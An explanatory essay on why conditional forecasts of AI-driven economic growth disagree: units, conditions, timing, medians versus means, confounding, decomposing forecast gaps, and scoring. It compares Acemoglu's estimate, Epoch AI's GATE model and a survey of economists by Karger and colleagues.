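When AI makes production more efficient, new machines and buildings earn more, so firms invest in more of them and output rises again. TFP growth leaves out this extra capital and GDP growth includes it. Suppose capital eventually grows as fast as output while the amount of labour stays the same. The growth-accounting equation then becomes $g_Y = g_A + \alpha g_Y$, or

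$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

where $1-\alpha$ is labour's share of income. With a labour share of 57%, a TFP gain of 0.66% becomes a GDP gain of 1.16%, the top of Acemoglu's range. The conversion gives too large an answer if investment takes longer than the forecast period to catch up, or if people work less.

Labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, is a third quantity. Karger and colleagues asked the same economists about all three, and the table shows their median forecasts of annual growth.

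| Quantity | Unconditional, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Unconditional, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour productivity | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| GDP | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

For the late 2040s, the rapid scenario adds 1.5 points to forecast labour productivity growth but only 1.0 point to forecast GDP growth. A reader who saw a 4.0% forecast in one article and a 3.5% forecast in another might think that two groups of economists disagreed.

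The median forecasts aren't fully consistent with each other. With a labour share of 60%, GDP should grow about 1.7 percentage points faster if TFP grows one point faster and investment catches up. The expected fall in the share of adults at work would reduce this by only about a tenth of a point. Either the economists expect little extra investment, or many of them answered each question separately. Converting a person's TFP forecast into GDP growth therefore gives the figure the accounting implies, which may differ from the one that person would have given.

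### When AI can do the work but firms don't use it

"AI can do most tasks" is a weaker condition than "firms use AI for most tasks", and growth should be lower under the weaker one. Suppose a forecaster expects 20% growth once firms use AI for most work and 3% until then. She thinks that if AI becomes able to do most work, there is a 40% chance that firms will use it for most work within the period. Her forecast is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 3 = 9.8% given capable AI, and 20% given widespread use. Two people who share her beliefs could publish these two different forecasts because they chose different conditions.

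The scenarios in the survey by Karger and colleagues, like the task shares in GATE, describe what AI can do. The economists surveyed allowed for use to lag behind those capabilities. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist 24% of working hours in 2030, compared with 10% in the unconditional forecast.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes capability from deployment and from social transformation. Its main example is a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment. However, the survey told respondents to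 judge feasibility rather than adoption in both cases, so the 69-year gap can't be an estimate of how long adoption takes. It mainly shows how much answers depend on whether people think about tasks or whole occupations. Sarma and colleagues report that even different framings of the same definition moved the dates by ten to fifteen years.

### When AGI comes too late to affect the figure

A person might be certain that AGI would cause explosive growth within twenty years of its arrival and still assign a probability below 100% to "explosive growth by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2100", because AGI might not arrive until 2095 and the growth might then start after 2100.

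We can estimate the size of this effect from the median dates given by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They imply a 75% chance that AGI arrives by 2065, if it arrives before 2100. Interpolating linearly from 2065 to 2100, the chance that it arrives by 2080 is about 86% under the same condition. Using those dates, our certain forecaster would answer 86%, and a reader might mistake the other 14% for doubt about economics.

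Differences in expected timing affect forecasts of average growth over a decade even more. Suppose two forecasters predict average growth from 2026 to 2035, on the condition that full automation happens by the end of 2035. Both expect growth of 2% a year before automation and 20% after it. If automation arrives at the start of 2028, average growth is 16.4%. If it arrives at the start of 2034, the average is 5.6%. The two could therefore give very different conditional forecasts because they expect automation at different times, even though they agree completely about what it does.

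The remedy is to require that the condition be met before the growth period starts. For example, a forecaster could estimate average growth from 2031 to 2035 if AI can do most tasks by the end of 2030. A forecaster could also estimate growth in the five years after full automation, whenever that comes, but would then need a separate estimate of when it will happen to say anything about the next decade.

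### What a median leaves out

Suppose growth will be either 2% or 20%. A forecaster who gives 20% growth a 40% chance, like the hypothetical Anna, has a median of 2% and a mean of 9.2%. If the chance of 20% growth rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from 2% to 20%, while the mean rises only from 10.8% to 11.2%. Two people with almost the same beliefs could therefore publish medians 18 percentage points apart.

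The formula that combines $p$, $g_1$ and $g_0$ needs means, but surveys often report only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Swanson's rule, a common rule of thumb, estimates the mean by weighting those percentiles 30%, 40% and 30%. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0% at those percentiles for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, so the estimated mean is 3.8%, slightly above the median.

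The rule fails when the extreme outcome has less than a 10% chance. Consider a forecaster who sees an 8% chance of 20% growth and otherwise expects about 2%, with a standard deviation of one point. Her mean is 3.4%, but her 90th percentile is only about 4.0%, so the rule estimates her mean at 2.3%. None of the percentiles she was asked for reveals the chance of 20% growth, which raises her mean well above 2%. To capture such possibilities, survey designers should also ask for the probability that growth exceeds some high threshold, such as 15%.

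### Growth with AGI and growth because of AGI

Worlds in which AGI arrives soon probably differ in other ways from worlds in which it doesn't. They may have more peace, more trade in computer chips and cheaper energy, all of which would raise growth even without AGI.

Suppose calm and troubled worlds are equally likely. Growth without AGI is 3% in a calm world and 2% in a troubled one, and AGI would add two points in either. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in a calm world and a 10% chance in a troubled one, then five out of six AGI worlds are calm, compared with about a third of the others. Expected growth is 4.8% with AGI and 2.4% without it. The difference is about 2.5 points, although AGI causes only two of them. The difference could also understate AGI's effect, for example if a war pushed governments to develop AI faster while it damaged the economy.

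Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote about jobs. They estimate that AI eliminates roughly ten million jobs by 2050, based on the difference between the share of adults in the labour force in the slow scenario (59.2%) and in the rapid scenario (55.0%). They describe this as the effect of moving between scenarios, not a cleanly identified effect of AI. The same caution applies to the 1.5-point difference in annual growth between the two scenarios in the late 2040s.

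None of this affects the unconditional forecast, for which a forecaster needs the growth she expects in worlds with AGI, whatever its cause. The causal effect matters to someone deciding whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts would change under different investment or diplomatic policies, so that governments can use them. But the answers would have the same weakness, because a government would probably adopt a strict AI policy in a world that already has problems with AI. To avoid this, forecasters would have to imagine changing the policy while holding everything else fixed.

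### Splitting the gap between two forecasters

Once two forecasters have each given $p$, $g_1$ and $g_0$ for the same condition, it is possible to say how much each belief contributes to the gap between their unconditional forecasts. Write each forecast as

$$E = g_0 + p\,d, \qquad d = g_1 - g_0$$

where $d$ is the growth premium, the extra growth expected if the condition holds. Let $\Delta$ mean B's value minus A's, and let a bar mean the average of the two. For any two products,

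$$p_B d_B - p_A d_A = \Delta p\,\bar d + \bar p\,\Delta d$$

which anyone can check by multiplying out the right-hand side. Since $\Delta d = \Delta g_1 - \Delta g_0$, the gap is

$$\Delta E = \Delta p\,\bar d + \bar p\,\Delta g_1 + (1-\bar p)\,\Delta g_0$$

Forecasters A and B are invented. A's views are close to those of the economists in the survey, and B expects a great deal from AI.

| | Probability of condition | Growth if it holds | Growth if it fails | Growth premium | Unconditional forecast |
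|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 1.2 points | 2.5% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 3% | 17 points | 11.5% |
| Difference | 36 points | 16.5 points | 0.7 points | 15.8 points | 9.0 points |
| Average | 32% | 11.75% | 2.65% | 9.1 points | 7.0% |

The formula splits the gap of 9.0 points as follows.

| Source of the gap | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the condition is | 0.36 × 9.1 | 3.3 points |
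| Growth if it holds | 0.32 × 16.5 | 5.3 points |
| Growth if it fails | 0.68 × 0.7 | 0.5 points |

Each contribution is the amount the gap would shrink if A and B agreed on the midpoint for that input and kept their other views. If they agreed on the midpoint for the probability, 32%, their forecasts would become 2.7% and 8.4%, and the gap would shrink by 3.3 percentage points. If they instead agreed on the midpoint for growth given the condition, the gap would shrink by 5.3 points.

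Meeting halfway is a convention, however, because the causes interact, as they did for the economist and the optimist earlier, and no method can assign the shared part to one cause on evidence alone. If A adopted B's probability of 50%, her forecast would rise by only 0.4 points, but if B adopted A's 14%, his would fall by 6.1 points. Disagreement about AI therefore explains 5% or 68% of the gap, depending on whose probability changes, and the formula gives the midpoint, 36%.

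The midpoint is still a good choice because it treats the two forecasters alike and splits the whole difference between their forecasts, with nothing left over. Someone could turn A's forecast into B's by replacing her three numbers one at a time, in any of six orders. Averaging each number's effect over all six orders gives exactly the split above, which game theorists call the Shapley value. But anyone who quotes the 36% should also quote the 5% and 68%.

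### The procedure applied to Acemoglu and GATE

| | Acemoglu | GATE, default run |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Addition to the level of TFP and GDP | Total growth of world output |
| Region | United States | World |
| Dates | Ten years | The years in which the run meets the condition |
| Condition | AI stays close to its present abilities | AI can do 50–70% of tasks, and investors expected it to |
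| Probability of the condition | Not given | Not given |
| Statistic | Single estimate | Single model run |
| What AI adds to annual GDP growth | 0.09–0.12 points | 27–30 points |

The last row has to use GDP. Acemoglu measures AI's effect on TFP, but GATE treats AI as added labour and holds TFP fixed, so a TFP comparison would compare his small gain with zero. GATE's addition is a range because Epoch AI leaves ordinary TFP growth out of the model. The 3% of recent world growth includes that TFP growth, so subtracting all of it from GATE's 30% would subtract too much.

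The two forecasts now use the same units but not the same conditions. To compare them further, both sides would need to forecast growth under a shared condition. For example, both could forecast US growth from 2031 to 2035, assuming that AI can do at least half of all tasks by the end of 2030.

| | Probability | Growth if it holds | Growth if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Missing | Missing | About 2.1%, if AI barely improves |
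| GATE's builders | Missing | 30%, for the world and in one run | Missing |

Four of the six numbers are missing, and the two that exist don't exactly match their categories. Acemoglu's 2.1% (ordinary growth of 2% plus his estimate) covers only the part of the "fails" column in which AI makes little progress. The 30% comes from settings that Potlogea and Ho do not fully believe. Nobody can calculate any of the three contributions to the gap, since each requires numbers from both sides. Even if both sides accepted 30% and 2.1%, their unconditional forecasts could differ by anywhere from 0 to 27.9 points, depending on the probabilities they gave.

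The most useful additions to the comparison would be Acemoglu's estimate of growth if AI could do half of all tasks, and the GATE builders' estimate of how likely AI is to reach that level by 2030.

### How to score a forecast whose condition may fail

Forecasting organisations often grade a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a conditional question, they use the score only if the condition holds; otherwise, they void the question and nobody gains or loses.

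Voiding keeps forecasters honest. Suppose a forecaster gives the condition probability $p$ and believes that, if it holds, growth will exceed 15% with probability $r$. She reports $q$. With voiding, her expected score is

$$p\left[r(1-q)^2 + (1-r)q^2\right]$$

This is lowest when $q = r$, whatever $p$ is, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If the organisers instead counted a failed condition as "no fast growth", her expected score would be

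$$pr(1-q)^2 + (1-pr)q^2$$

which is lowest when $q = pr$. With $p$ at 14% and $r$ at 60%, she would do best to report 8.4%. The organisers would think they had collected a conditional probability, but would really have the probability that the condition holds *and* growth is fast.

For forecasts of a growth rate, the scoring rule determines which statistic people should report. Squared error rewards the mean and absolute error rewards the median. If a question doesn't state its scoring rule, some people may report the mean and others the median.

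The main drawback of voiding is that questions with unlikely conditions are rarely scored. Asking more questions doesn't help if they share a condition. If an organiser asks a hundred questions that all depend on rapid AI progress, and the economists' 14% estimate is right, there is an 86% chance that all of them will be void. Forecasters also have little reason to work hard on questions they expect to be void.

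In the survey by Karger and colleagues, each person forecast growth for 2025–2029 under three scenarios. Once the expert panel chose which scenario had happened, one of each person's forecasts could be compared with actual growth. Anyone with the survey answers could do the scoring. This comparison could never test a growth premium, because growth in the two scenarios that didn't happen would remain unknown.

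Waiting for the outcome might also not settle whether A or B is the better forecast. B gives the condition 3.6 times the probability that A does. A reader who trusted them equally beforehand should therefore put 78% on B's probability being the better one if the condition holds, and 63% on A's if it fails. Growth would be decisive if the condition held, since A predicts 3.5% and B predicts 20%. If it failed, they predict 2.3% and 3%, a difference that one recession could hide. Their largest disagreement can therefore be tested clearly only if the condition holds, which A gives a low probability.

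Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Until more forecasts resolve, readers have little track record for judging whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust.

### What can be checked earlier

Some evidence will arrive before anyone can tell whether the conditions were met. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study also forecast several other measures for 2030 in each scenario. The table gives their median forecasts.

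| Measure | Starting value | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours that generative AI assists | 3.4% (2024) | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Annual labour productivity growth | 1.9% (2025) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Labour's share of income | 55.5% (2025) | 55% | 54% | 52% |

Assisted hours and electricity are the most useful for telling the scenarios apart, because they are about three times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Unemployment is much less useful, because the economists expected 5% in both the slow and moderate scenarios and 6% in the rapid one, and an ordinary recession could easily change it by more than one percentage point.

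These measures depend on how much people use AI as well as on what it can do, so they are most informative alongside direct tests of AI's abilities. If tests in 2029 showed AI matching the best freelance programmers and paralegals while it assisted only 8% of working hours, B would have been right about capability, but A's low growth forecast would also look better. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either development should raise $p$ but would be little evidence about $g_1$.

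A model run can be checked even sooner, because it produces a value for every year. GATE's default run puts AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, and Potlogea and Ho report that two of the optional settings lower it only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made $448 billion of capital investments in 2025, less than 2% of the model's figure. Other firms also invest in AI, and some of the $448 billion was spent on other things, but neither correction comes close to closing a gap of more than fiftyfold.

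That is strong evidence against the default run's timetable, including its 23% growth in 2027. It is much weaker evidence about what growth would be if AI could do half of all tasks, because a world that invested less could still reach that point later.
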